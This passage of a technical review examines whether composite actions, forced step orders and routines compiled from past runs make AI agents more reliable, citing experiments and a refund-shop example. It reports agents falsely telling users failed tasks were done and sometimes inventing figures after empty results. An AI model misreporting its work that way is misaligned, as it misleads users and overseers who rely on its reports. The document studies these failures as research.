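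However, Yagubyan counted a run as correct only if it used all the tools the task required. An agent that sometimes skips a required tool therefore scores lower on both similarity and correctness, so part of the correlation comes from how the two were measured. The finding about arguments is also uncertain. With at most 114 combinations of model and task to compare, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3, close to the 0.32 that Yagubyan found for sequences.

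The comparison also covers different tasks, and some tasks may cause both varied sequences and failure. Lee avoided this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. Across 488 such cases, successful runs used tools closer to the usual set, by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lee estimates that this difference goes with a 5.3-point higher chance of success.

The gap between successful and failed runs appeared late, with no clear difference halfway through. When a model's runs began with different tools, those with the less common first call succeeded 51.3% of the time, about the same as other runs in the mixed cases. Lee concludes that agents gradually drift away from the usual route and then fail. But the gap would also appear late if the failure came before the drift, since an agent that is already failing may try unusual tools or stop before it reaches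 the usual final ones.

Runs tend to overlap most at the start, which is why the method of Abuzakuk and colleagues produced login routines. But in Lee's data, differences at the start had little to do with success, so developers who put a composite action there could make runs more alike without making them more successful.

### What the model can still vary

A composite action leaves some arguments to the model, and whether variation in them is harmless depends on the tools. In Yagubyan's simulation, a search for "alice" could find the same contact as a search for "Alice". With Weber and Taneja's stored queries, such differences caused some errors. They wrote 80 test questions to be hard to match with a query, and the system answered 50 of them and got 13 wrong. In nine of the 13, it chose the right query but filled in the wrong value, and three of those nine values differed from the correct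 ones only in capitalisation.

An agent that calls tools one at a time might see an empty result and try another spelling, but it can't do this when a composite action passes the result straight to the next step. A monitor that checks the sequence of calls would also miss the mistake, because the sequence is correct. Weber and Taneja found that their check, which ignores argument values, could not have detected 11 of the 13 errors at any setting.

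The model can also fail to call the routine. Coding agents often have "skills", which are written procedures that may come with scripts. An agent sees only a skill's name and description until it opens the skill. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) planned 20,400 trials to measure how often agents open the relevant skill. Their paper, *Skill Roulette*, illustrates the problem with a workflow that needs four skills. If the agent has an independent 60% chance of opening each one, it will open all four only about 13% of the time.

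An agent that ignores a composite action can still complete the task with atomic tools, but it takes a different route. If it calls the composite action with probability u, the chance that two runs make the same choice is:

u² + (1 − u)²

If the agent uses the composite action in 60% of runs, two independent runs have a 52% chance of making the same choice about whether to use it. At 95%, the chance is about 91%. If the agent had previously followed the same atomic steps every time, the new tool would make its runs less alike. Developers therefore need to measure both how often the agent uses a composite action on repeated runs of the same task and how well the routine works when called.

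The same problem occurs with saved scripts. In *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026), agents had a frozen package of instructions and scripts, but their results still changed between repeated trials on 20 of 85 tasks. In one task, a calculation about earthquakes and tectonic plates, some runs failed because the agent's search command stopped before it reached the package's folder. The two runs that found the package's solver passed.

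### Forcing the order of the steps

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested whether forcing an agent to follow a set order of steps makes its runs identical. One task was to calculate the expected losses on 12 loans, four of which had invalid data, and the other was to classify ten contract clauses. Each task had four steps in sequence. Two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B, attempted both tasks 100 times in each of three versions.

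In the first version, the agent chose its own steps. In the second, code set the order, allowed only one tool at each step, checked its output and retried if the check failed. The third version also required the model to submit a plan before it called any tools, and code rejected any plan that didn't match the set order. The table shows how many runs in each group exactly matched the group's most common record.

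| Task and model | Free choice | Forced order | Forced order and checked plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

According to Dhage's statistical tests, forcing the order of steps raised exact reproducibility in one of the four cases, lowered it in two and made no clear difference in the fourth. In an ordinary comparison of proportions, only one of these changes is significant at the 5% level, Gemma's drop on contract clauses (p ≈ 0.01). Chance alone would produce changes as large as the other two about 7% or 8% of the time.

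Forcing the order of steps could appear to make runs less alike because the record included the model's written plan. A plan that said "load_document" counted as different from one that said "Load Document", even if every later step was the same. Dhage found that successful runs of the free version were already nearly identical in their tools, step order and outputs. Forcing the order could therefore remove little real variation, and the scores mostly reflected differences in wording.

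A change in what was recorded could account for most of the rise from 38% to 100% with the checked plan. Once the code accepted a plan, it logged a standard version of the steps instead of the model's own text, so all accepted plans looked the same however the model had written them. A fairer comparison would have left the plan's wording out of the record for all three versions, and the free agents would probably have scored close to 100% too.

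The paper's abstract reports 100% for all four cases, but its table shows 98% for Qwen on loan losses, because the model failed to call a required tool in two of the 100 runs, even after retries. These two failures matter more to a user than hundreds of differences in a plan's wording.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, offer a better way to decide which differences count. They treat two results, y and y′, as equivalent if they agree on the properties that later steps use:

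y ≡ y′ if and only if π(y) = π(y′)

Here π selects those properties. For the loan task, it might select the loss figures and the list of invalid loans. Two runs with different plans would then count as the same if their figures and lists matched.

Agents already completed 97% to 100% of tasks with both free choice and forced order, so there was little room for improvement. The clearest effects were on token use and speed. With a checked plan, the agents used about 15% to 17% fewer tokens than with free choice. Qwen became 14% to 25% faster, but Gemma became 41% to 47% slower, possibly because the code rejected its plans more often. The tasks had four fixed steps, so they didn't test what happens when the right next step depends on an earlier result.

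### Repeated runs with and without fixed routines

A direct test of composite actions would run the same agent many times on the same tasks, with and without them, and change nothing else. ARTIC reported a large gain in repeated success with compiled workflows, but it also narrowed what the model read and split up difficult decisions, which may account for some of the gain. Newer experiments each change something else too, but they help separate the possible causes.

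Weber and Taneja compared their stored queries with four models that wrote database queries from scratch. Each model answered 42 questions three times. Claude Sonnet 5 produced identical query text all three times on 26 questions, and the other three models did so on 11 to 13. In a separate test, the stored-query system received 456 requests it could handle, five times each, and chose the same query and values every time a request was repeated.

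Requiring identical text is much stricter than requiring a correct answer. Sonnet was right in 86.5% of its attempts and got 85.7% of the questions right all three times. These figures imply that it got 36 questions right every time, five wrong every time and one right in only some runs. Its wording varied on 16 questions, but this almost never affected whether the answer was correct.

The stored queries answered all 42 questions correctly every time. Nearly all of their advantage over Sonnet came from five questions that Sonnet consistently got wrong, so little of it came from reducing variation. Weber and Taneja also chose the 14 types of question themselves, and these suited stored queries. Their experiment shows that a correct routine for a known type of question can outperform a model, but it is weaker evidence about requests that vary more.

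Repeated success can also improve mostly because average performance improves. *XRepoSkill* (2026) tested a coding agent with and without skills learned from other projects, running it four times on each task in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks.

| Result over four runs | Without learned skills | With learned skills |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 45.6% | 58.6% |
| Solved at least once | 77.9% | 89.4% |
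| Solved every time | 17.7% | 32.7% |
| Solved in some runs but not all | 60.2% | 56.7% |

The skills made the agent better at the work but hardly more consistent from run to run. The share of tasks it solved every time nearly doubled, but the share it solved on some runs and failed on others hardly fell.

Another possibility is that composite actions help simply because the model makes fewer calls. Xu, Saghir and colleagues tested this indirectly in *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026). Three models each tried to fix 65 software bugs ten times with each of six sets of tools, making 11,700 attempts in total. With the basic set, the agent typed commands into a shell, the standard text interface to a computer. Another set added small tools for common operations such as searching a file or replacing text. A third had the agent write Python programs that could combine many operations in one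 step. The table shows the estimated chance that nine attempts in a row would succeed.

| Model | Shell only | Shell and small tools | Python programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

Python programs reduced steps by 41.6% but didn't improve repeated success for any of the models. The models wrote a new program each time, so they still made most of the same decisions, in fewer calls. A composite action has to remove decisions as well as calls for the shorter chain to make an agent more reliable.

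The small tools raised repeated success for all three models. Xu, Saghir and colleagues suggest that the tools prevented malformed commands and broken edits, which were more common with the weakest model. Kimi and Claude each gained the equivalent of only one or two of the 65 bugs, which may be due to chance. Qwen gained the equivalent of about five. Fixing the details of a single operation may therefore help a weak model considerably, even when the model still chooses every step.

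Finally, some variation may come from outside the model. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) ran three small models three times on the desktop tasks in OSWorld. It compared ordinary sampling with deterministic decoding, which removes both random sampling and the effects of batch size. A third version also gave the agent the same written plan on every run.

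| Model | Sampling: average / all three runs | Deterministic: average / all three runs | Deterministic with fixed plan: average / all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 32.9% / 22.2% | 29.3% / 16.6% | 31.3% / 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 22.6% / 12.5% | 25.9% / 18.0% | 26.2% / 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 25.3% / 15.2% | 29.0% / 20.5% | 26.4% / 16.9% |

In the deterministic runs, the two figures in each cell still differ by 8 to 13 points, compared with 10 to 11 points under ordinary sampling. They would be equal if the model's randomness were the only cause of variation, so something else must have varied, such as the timing of the screenshots or the state of the desktop. A composite action would face the same variation, with no model between its steps to respond to it.

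The fixed plan made little consistent difference, but it was only written guidance that each model wrote for itself before attempting the task. Plans based on earlier runs worked better for some larger models. After two rounds of revision, the rate of success on all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi, but fell slightly for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 67.3% to 66.2%.

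Before those tests, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had rewritten the task instructions to state exactly what counted as success. This raised GPT-5's rate from 45.4% to 57.6%, a larger gain than the later plans produced, and Claude's from 61.2% to 67.3%. The rewritten instructions drew on the scoring code, so they gave the agents information that a real user might not provide. Still, the gains suggest that some runs differ because the request has several reasonable interpretations. Similarly, Yagubyan found that argument consistency was 0.52 on ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others. A composite action can apply the same interpretation every time, but only the user knows whether that interpretation is right.

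## Can a correct routine be inferred from past runs?

When an agent has done a job many times, developers would like to turn the record of those runs into code instead of writing the routine by hand. AWO needs an expert to decide which recorded steps are equivalent, and CIPO counts which calls most often follow each other. Other systems from 2026 try to infer why one call followed another, so that code can make the same connection without the model. They can recover much of what an agent did, but past runs don't show how to make a decision that never came up in them.

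### What a recording leaves out

Suppose an agent doing the passport task reads the manual for the document service, searches for "Alise" and finds nobody, searches for "Alice", looks up the company's address, and fetches the passport. Only the second search and the fetch were necessary. Code that copied the whole run would repeat the three unnecessary steps every time, including the misspelled search.

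The order of tool calls in a past run doesn't show which ones matter. *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) gives three reasons why two calls might be next to each other. The second call may use the first one's result, it may be a retry after the first one failed, or the two may be unrelated.

A recording also shows only the path the agent took. Process mining, which reconstructs business procedures from computer logs, has the same problem. *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (2020) notes that a log typically contains only a fraction of the paths a process can take, and that no log can contain every path through a loop. *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data* (2021) therefore treats a log as a finite sample and estimates how likely new runs are to fit the reconstructed procedure.

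Rare cases take many runs to find. If 5% of requests need a particular branch, 20 runs have a 36% chance of missing it, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. A single example may still not show when to take that branch.

Recordings of past runs sometimes don't contain enough information to determine every value in a routine. In *Trace2ST* (2026), a language model reconstructed the programs of industrial controllers from recordings of their inputs and outputs. 43 of 47 programs reproduced the recording exactly, and average agreement with withheld recordings was 0.94. In a preliminary trial, however, the recording showed only a minimum length for a timer, so even a better model could not have determined the correct value from it. The model assumed one second when the true value was 1.5, and agreement with withheld recordings was 0.70.

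### How TraceCompiler builds a routine

El Yadouni and Li's system is a set of written instructions that a language model follows to analyse an agent's runs. It first groups runs with similar requests and tool calls. Its settings make it more likely to split one kind of job across two groups than to mix two kinds in one group, because each half of a split job can still produce a working routine. In a trial on 720 conversations, only about half fell into groups large enough to use. Those groups rarely mixed different subjects, but El Yadouni and Li could not reproduce the grouping from the data they released.

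The next stage removes accidental calls. Counting repeated calls doesn't show whether they were necessary, so the system compares their arguments:

- If the arguments change slightly until a call succeeds, as with "Alise" and "Alice", the earlier calls were failed attempts, and only the last one stays.
- If each call has a different subject, such as a search for each of seven songs, the routine needs all of them and can run them at the same time.
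- If only a page number rises from one call to the next, the calls become a loop.

The system also drops calls whose results the agent never used, such as reading a manual.

It then looks for dependencies. It accepts that call B depends on call A only if an argument of B contains a value that came from A and could not have come from the user's request, fixed settings, a tool's default values or any other earlier call. For each link, it records the value, the supposed source and the alternatives it checked, so a developer can review the reasoning. If another source is plausible, it labels the link "suspected" and doesn't use it to set the order of the calls. This keeps false links out of the routine, but if a suspected link is real, the code doesn't guarantee that its two calls run in the right order.

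Finally, the system determines how to fill each argument. The value can be a constant, part of the user's request, a copy of an earlier result, or something code can calculate from an earlier result. The system leaves any other value to a model, as a residual decision.

These labels can be wrong when the log is incomplete. If every recorded run fetched a passport and the log omits the users' requests, "passport" looks like a constant. Login details also need care because the access token that a login returns can expire, even though the user's password may stay the same for months. The routine therefore has to copy a fresh token instead of storing an old one.

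### Testing the dependency rule

El Yadouni and Li tested a simplified version of the rule, which runs as ordinary code without a model, on T1, a collection of computer-generated conversations about travel planning. Each conversation comes with a program that shows which calls depend on which. They replaced the program's variable names with neutral labels, so the rule could see that two calls involved the same value but not which call had produced it. The test covered 15,775 known links between calls.

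In the table, precision is the share of proposed links that were real, and recall is the share of real links that the rule found. The last column is derived from these two.

| How the rule finds links | Precision | Recall | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two consecutive calls | 0.584 | 0.908 | about 10,200 |
| Consecutive calls that recur in at least 60% of similar runs | 0.617 | 0.842 | about 8,200 |
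| Calls that share a value | 0.928 | 0.943 | about 1,150 |

Excluding infrequent pairs of calls removed only a fifth of the false links and caused more of the real ones to be missed. Frequency is weak evidence that one call needs another, though it may be a good guide to which sequences are worth bundling.

The third rule had an advantage because it used the shared values, while the other two used only the order of the calls. In this dataset, a shared value almost always meant a real dependency. It was harder to identify which earlier call had produced the value. The rule left an average of 8.2 candidates and selected the most recent one.

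Precision depended heavily on how a candidate was chosen. When El Yadouni and Li chose among the same candidates at random, precision fell from 0.928 to 0.403, and when they chose the earliest, it fell to 0.146. They also tried accepting a link only when a single candidate remained, which is closer to the principle behind the system. Every link accepted this way was correct, but the method found only 7% of the real ones.

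The full system, in which a model can also use the type of value each call returns, reached 0.992 for both precision and recall on 250 links. This result comes from a single run. The model's version was not recorded, and its individual answers have not been released.

If its misses were independent, the rule, with a recall of 0.943, would find all the real links in a routine that has five only about 75% of the time.

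Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, recovered the dependencies between steps in six collections of agent runs and used them to predict which runs would fail. Within a collection, a preregistered test could not distinguish the recovered links from fake ones that kept the number of links at each step but attached them to different steps. A dependency graph can therefore seem informative even when it adds little beyond the number of links.

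### A payment request with a missing branch

El Yadouni and Li used the full system on two jobs from AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated everyday apps. In the first, the agent asks somebody for money through Venmo. Three recorded runs contained 34 calls, about half of which looked up how the apps' tools worked. One run logged in twice because the first password was wrong, and another read three pages of the user's friend list.

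If the user is already logged in, the compiled routine needs 11 calls, three for each of two requests and five for a third that reads three pages. The system also traced a password to a result from nine calls earlier, a link that a rule based on adjacent calls would have missed.

In two runs, the agent found the recipient in the user's Venmo friends, and in the other, it found them in the phone's contacts. Nothing in the runs showed how to choose between the two sources, so the system left that decision to a model.

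El Yadouni and Li withheld each run in turn to test the routine on tasks it had not learned from. The routine could search for the recipient only in places the other two runs had used. If it found nobody, it had to stop and escalate without requesting money. AppWorld then applied seven checks to the result.

| Withheld run | Where the other two runs found the recipient | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
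| First | Venmo friends and phone contacts | 7 of 7 |
| Second | Venmo friends only | 1 of 7, after escalating |
| Third | Venmo friends and phone contacts | 7 of 7 |

The routine passed 15 of the 21 checks. It failed on the second task because the recipient was only in the phone contacts, and neither of the other runs included a search there. Stopping was the right response because the alternative was to request money from a stranger.

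The seven checks on a task are not independent, so the number of tasks the routine completed, two out of three, is more informative. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. The routine also had human help. El Yadouni and Li have no software that can run the compiled workflow, so they translated it into calls by hand. They also wrote rules to extract details from these particular requests, and used them in place of the model for the decision it was supposed to make.

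An earlier version of their study claimed that the routine needed to search both the phone contacts and the friend list to find the recipient. They withdrew the claim after testing each search separately, because searching the phone contacts alone worked in all three tasks. Two runs had used the friend list but could have succeeded without it.

El Yadouni and Li's first correction was also wrong. They reported that the friend list worked for only one task, but it worked for two. Their test program had left out the search term and the page number, so it looked only at the first page of an unfiltered list. They conclude that developers need to check the test program as well as the routine. Developers can use a simulator to try paths an agent did not take, but a company can't safely do this with real payment requests.

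### A playlist routine the system refused to write

The second job involves a to-do list of songs and a Spotify playlist. From three runs containing 106 calls, the system correctly kept the separate search for each song and dropped a repeated, unused lookup of the to-do projects. But it could not determine whether the agent had added the songs to the playlist or removed them, because the processed log used the same name for viewing, adding and removing, and omitted the song and playlist identifiers. The instructions the agent read did not resolve this, because in every run it read those for both adding and removing.

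The system produced no routine, because its rules forbid one when an action is irreversible and the runs don't show what the action is. The rules also forbid leaving such a choice to a model at run time, on the grounds that the model would have less evidence than the system had during the analysis.

That reasoning is doubtful here. A model at run time would see the user's request, which would probably say whether to add or remove the songs. The exported logs did not include the requests, so the refusal was sensible, but logs that included them might have made it unnecessary.

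The Venmo routine also lets a model decide whom to ask for money, which is risky. El Yadouni and Li recommend human approval for irreversible actions such as requesting money, but their system did not add an approval step to the routine.

They compiled only these two of AppWorld's 56 recurring jobs, so they do not know how often the system would refuse. Across all 56, a median of 51.4% of calls were manual lookups or exact repeats, so many calls could be removed, but the share of jobs that would produce a correct routine could still be small. They did not measure the cost of the analysis or test the part that matches new requests to routines. A wrong match could run the payment routine for a request that needed something else.

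### Comparing many runs

Developers can reduce the effect of accidents in one run by comparing it with other runs. *AgentTrails* (2026) lines up several runs to find their reusable parts. *SKILL-DISCO* (Guo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) also turns the shared parts into code.

In one example, an agent in a simulated house looks in two drawers, on a desk and on a bed before picking up a book. In another run, it looks on two shelves and in two drawers before picking up a mug. The places differ, but both runs fit the same loop: go to the next place, open it if it can be opened, look for the object, and take it once it appears. Comparing the runs shows that the loop doesn't depend on the particular places searched.

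Guo and colleagues' system has a model rewrite each successful run as a program and divide it into smaller goals. It then groups similar pieces from different runs, writes one routine for each common group and tests it on further tasks. They built routines from 200 tasks in ALFWorld, the household simulation, and 406 in WebArena. They then measured success on another 134 ALFWorld tasks and 406 WebArena tasks, using GPT-4o.

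| Benchmark and agent | Without routines | With routines |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, step-by-step agent (ReAct) | 82.0% | 92.4% |
| ALFWorld, agent that writes code | 96.3% | 99.3% |
| WebArena, step-by-step agent (ReAct) | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| WebArena, agent that writes code | 20.0% | 22.9% |

Success rose in all four comparisons, but only the first gain is more than two standard errors. The benchmark's shared task templates may also explain part of the WebArena gains.

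Comparing runs made a large difference in a further test by Guo and colleagues. When they built routines from individual runs, they got 43 overlapping routines instead of five, and the code-writing agent's success on ALFWorld fell from 99.3% to 53.0%, far below the 96.3% it achieved with no routines. The agent often called the wrong variant or fell back on long sequences of steps. Giving the agent the shared routines as written descriptions instead of code reduced success only to 97.0%, a difference of about three tasks.

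Guo and colleagues assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is true of ALFWorld's simulated house but less so of many websites. On WebArena, 21.5% of calls to the finished routines produced an error, compared with none on ALFWorld, even though every routine had passed its tests. The system also needs successful runs to learn from, so it helps little with tasks where agents rarely succeed.

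### Guessing the missing conditions

Neither of the household runs shows what to do if the object isn't anywhere in the house. TraceCompiler would leave such a gap open, but *Lifting Traces to Logic* (Shao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose the missing conditions. For example, from a run in which an agent opens a fridge, the system might infer that the agent should open the fridge only if the door is closed. The system then checks whether the new code would have taken the same actions in the recorded situations. This check can expose a bad explanation of what the agent did, but it can't test a branch that no recorded run took.

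The system learned from only two runs for each type of household task, one purchase in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and three simple runs in TextCraft (a text version of crafting in Minecraft). The table gives success rates with GPT-4o. The fixed scripts come from ASI, an earlier method that saves sequences of actions without conditions.

| Benchmark | No routines | Fixed scripts | Inferred conditions | Inferred conditions, repaired during use |
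|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 85.8% | 70.6% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| WebShop | 20.0% | 7.5% | 30.5% | 44.5% |
| TextCraft | 62.0% | 77.8% | 78.5% | 95.2% |

On ALFWorld and WebShop, agents with fixed scripts did worse than agents with no routines, while agents whose routines had inferred conditions did better. On TextCraft, the conditions made almost no difference until the system could repair its routines. Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines as text instead of code, scored 32.2% on WebShop, slightly more than code routines that hadn't been repaired.

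When a routine failed and the agent found a way to recover, the system added the recovery to the routine as a new branch. These repairs raised success by 4.5 to 16.7 points. Gains this large suggest that the original examples left out many of the situations the agent later met. The system made the repairs during the test, so the repaired versions' scores don't show how well a finished routine would work on new tasks.

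A wrong guess in a simulated kitchen wastes a few steps, and the agent can try again. The same approach would be riskier for the Venmo routine, where a wrong guess might go unnoticed until the agent had sent a payment request to the wrong person.

### Replaying a routine before using it

A routine from a single run can work better if a person has already described the general procedure. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillCache, an NVIDIA system that combines written instructions with one completed run. SkillCache turns mechanical steps into code, leaves judgement to a model, and replays the code in a fresh copy of the environment before anyone uses it.

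The first attempt compiled programs from the instructions alone. These programs failed visibly on 32 of 84 tasks and gave wrong answers without an error on ten others. Instructions often leave out details that a run reveals, such as the exact form of a tool's output.

To test whether a routine compiled from one run could handle new requests, Ni and colleagues changed the data or a stated value in 23 cases so that the original answer would be wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average score was 0.83 out of 1 with the compiled routine and 0.81 without it. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average was 0.93 with the routine and 0.88 without it. Both differences are within the variation between runs, so the routines seem to have cut token use by 72% to 82% without making the answers worse. All 23 cases came from tasks the agent had originally completed, which made a usable routine more likely.

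Three of Sonnet's routines gave wrong answers because their code contained values from the original request. They had passed the replay because it used that same request. A second request with a different known answer would have exposed the mistake.

A replay also needs to check the result, not just whether the code reaches the end. *PreAct* (Li, 2026) describes a phone routine that filled in a new contact's details and pressed "Save" without an error, but left no contact in the address book. PreAct compiles a routine from a single successful run, replays it from a clean state, and keeps it only if the benchmark's own scoring program confirms that the replay completed the task.

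With this check, an agent solved an average of 1.2 more of 15 phone tasks on its second attempt than on its first. Without it, the agent solved 1.4 fewer because it reused faulty routines. On 12 tasks in the admin pages of a simulated shop, the check rejected about 83% of the routines. Many of these had to read an answer from a page that had since changed.

A routine that passes the check may not suit other tasks. *SkillDroid* (2026) reports that all 79 replays of its phone routines succeeded, but these covered 15 recurring types of task. When Li gave an agent routines from six desktop tasks and tested it on 30 others, it solved 55.6%, compared with about 67% in a single set of runs without the routines. The agent sometimes retrieved a routine for a task that only sounded similar.

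Few companies have a program that can score every request against a known correct result. Replaying a routine also repeats its effects, such as sending an email. Li therefore suggests testing it in an isolated copy of the system, undoing its changes afterwards, or checking the final state without repeating the actions.

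## What happens when a fixed routine meets an unexpected situation?

Past runs can't supply a branch for a case they never contained, but even a routine that was correct when someone wrote it can fail later, because data, networks and tools change. Take an invented online shop whose agent handles refunds. A developer bundles three tools into one composite action, REFUND_ORDER:

1. FIND_ORDER searches for the customer's order.
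2. ISSUE_REFUND pays back a given amount.
3. SEND_NOTICE emails the customer to say that the money is on its way.

The search only reads data, but the shop can't easily take back a refund and can't unsend an email. A mistake in the first step may therefore be harmless at first but cost the shop money by the third.

### An ambiguous search result

Suppose a customer who recently bought two kettles writes that their new kettle doesn't work. Code that takes the first match may pick the wrong one, as it could with the two Alices in the passport task, and the model sees only a report that the refund succeeded. A step-by-step agent could ask which kettle the customer means before refunding anything, but it could also pick the wrong one without asking.

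The usual remedy is a precondition check, which stops the routine unless certain conditions hold. Here the code could require exactly one matching order, which must belong to the customer and not already have a refund. The check takes almost no compute, but the agent now has to make another model call or ask a question whenever a customer has two matching orders. The check also doesn't help if the search returns only one order and it's the wrong one.

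That can happen when a service handles a request incorrectly but reports success. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. When they wrote the range as "51,200", the correct format for the service, they got 28,417 people. When they wrote "51-200", they got 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, so the service had evidently ignored the range. In the shop, a date in the wrong format could make FIND_ORDER search the customer's whole history.

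Li and colleagues sent 219 altered requests to services from 27 vendors. Among the requests that the services did not interpret correctly, 111 involved permitted values or formats that the tool's schema listed in a form software could check, and none of these failed silently. Another 61 involved values or formats given only in a written description, and 44 of those failed silently. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the platform that relayed the requests and caught 110 of the 111 errors. Still, it makes sense that a platform can enforce only the rules its software can read.

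Having a model reason between steps gave little protection. When 12 models used some of these services for ordinary tasks, 94 runs ended with an empty result. The agent tried a different value in only 11 of them, and never recovered a real answer. In 41% of the runs it told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% it invented a figure. A step-by-step agent might therefore tell the customer that they never bought a kettle, whereas REFUND_ORDER with a precondition check would at least stop at the empty result.

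Adding the permitted values to the schema cut failures for one search field from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. This fix works for both kinds of agent, but the tool's publisher has to apply it.

### A refund without a notice, or two refunds

Suppose the refund goes through but the email server is down. If REFUND_ORDER reports only that it failed, the model may reasonably call it again, and the customer gets a second refund. A step-by-step agent has the successful refund in its context, so it needs to retry only the email, although it could overlook the email failure and tell the user that everything worked.

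The routine can avoid this by returning a partial trace of the steps it completed, as CIPO's soft interruption does. The model then has to read more text and still interpret it correctly. Alternatively, the code can save its progress and resume at the email.

Another remedy is a compensating step, which reverses an earlier step's effect. The shop could cancel the refund when the email fails, but this would be worse than sending the email late, because the shop owes the customer the money. Compensation is more useful when, for example, a routine has reserved a replacement kettle but no courier is available, so the reservation has to be released. A developer has to write and test a compensating step for each effect, and that step can also fail. For a sent email, the best available compensation is a second email with a correction.

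A different problem arises when ISSUE_REFUND pays the customer but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the code treats the timeout as a failure and retries, it pays the customer again. If 50 of the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds time out and 20 of those had gone through, automatic retries will pay 20 customers twice. A step-by-step agent might look up the order before retrying, but it might also treat the payment as failed without checking, or check before the payment appears in the record.

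Programmers prevent a retry from paying a refund twice by making the operation idempotent, which means that repeating it has no further effect. The code creates a unique key for each refund and sends the same key with every attempt. If the service has already processed that key, it returns the original result instead of paying again. The service has to support such keys and store them for as long as retries might arrive.

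Using the order number alone as the key would block a legitimate second refund for another item in the same order, while creating a new key for each attempt would not prevent duplicate refunds. The model can easily create a new key by mistake if it takes over after a timeout and calls ISSUE_REFUND itself, so the partial trace should include the original key.

Step-by-step agents cope well with visible faults. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults such as API and authentication errors, with a probability of 0.2, into the work of agents built on 15 models. Most agents succeeded nearly as often as they did without the faults, and they also coped with changes to tool names and data formats. But if the failed calls had no effect, an agent could do well in such a test by retrying after every error, and that agent would still pay twice in the shop. Incorrect charges and refunds were these agents'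 most common rule violation on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The study didn't test composite actions, so it doesn't show whether they would cope better or worse.

### A renamed field

Suppose the refund service renames its "amount" field to "refund_amount". REFUND_ORDER still sends "amount", but the service ignores any field it doesn't recognise and refunds the whole order when a request gives no amount. A customer who returns a $10 lid from a $60 order now receives $60, and the service reports success. The same error will occur with every partial refund until someone notices.

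A step-by-step agent receives the current tool definition with each request, so it could use the new name. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do this. They built a calendar, a task list and an email service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar listed participants under "attendees" in one version and "guests" in the other. Six models did a task on one version, then a similar task on either the same version or the other one. An outdated call returned the same success message as a correct one.

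| Documentation | No earlier task | Earlier task on the same version | Earlier task on the other version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88–100% | 100% | 26–49% |
| Incomplete | 63% | 100% | 23% |

The incomplete documentation gave the range of a number but not what the number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. With complete documentation, success depended on the kind of change. Even when the tool definition listed the new field or value, agents that had used the other version succeeded only 49% of the time, because they often copied their earlier call. In 347 of the 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user the task was done.

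An agent that reasons before every call can behave much like a fixed script once it has a successful call to copy. In a related test, more practice made this worse, and the success rate after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 26% with ten.

Xu and colleagues also compared ways of storing the experience. Outdated experience reduced success by 53 points when the earlier conversation stayed in the agent's context, and by 20 to 30 points when the agent started a new session with notes or a saved script. The script came with written notes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fixed code.

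Checking the result was the most effective remedy that didn't depend on complete documentation. When Xu and colleagues told agents to read back what the service had stored and correct any mistake, success after a change rose from 46% to 91% with complete documentation and from 23% to 69% with incomplete documentation. These agents averaged 6.5 model calls per task with complete documentation and 10.6 with incomplete documentation, compared with about three for agents whose experience was still valid.

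A composite action can make this check without calling the model, because its code can read the order record and compare the two amounts. But the check would find the $60 refund only after the shop had paid it. The service could prevent the payment by rejecting fields it doesn't recognise, although Xu and colleagues did not test this. They did test a service that returned the stored record after every change, which raised success from 45% to 79%. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the mistake but did not correct it.

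A version check can stop the routine before it makes a payment. The developer records the version of each tool the routine was built for, and the code blocks the routine if any version has changed. The check also stops the routine after harmless updates, and it misses any change the service makes without a new version number. It has to be in code, because telling agents about the update raised their success only from 46% to 50%.

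*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective check called SkillGuard, which extracts the assumptions a skill makes about its environment and tests them against current conditions. For example, a version number counts as an assumption if it appears in a list of required software, but not if it appears in a comment. With the best model, SkillGuard found 76% of known problems and raised no false alarms. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that proactive checks of this kind were largely absent from current systems.

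Finding an outdated skill is also easier than repairing it. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six leading agents the full list of code changes in a new software release and asked them to update the related skills. Their scores for removing outdated content while keeping valid content ranged from 29.9% to 69.7%.

### One approval for several effects

The shop may require an employee to approve each use of REFUND_ORDER. If the approval request appears before the routine starts, FIND_ORDER hasn't run yet, so the employee doesn't know which order the code will refund. The approval also authorises an email that the employee hasn't read.

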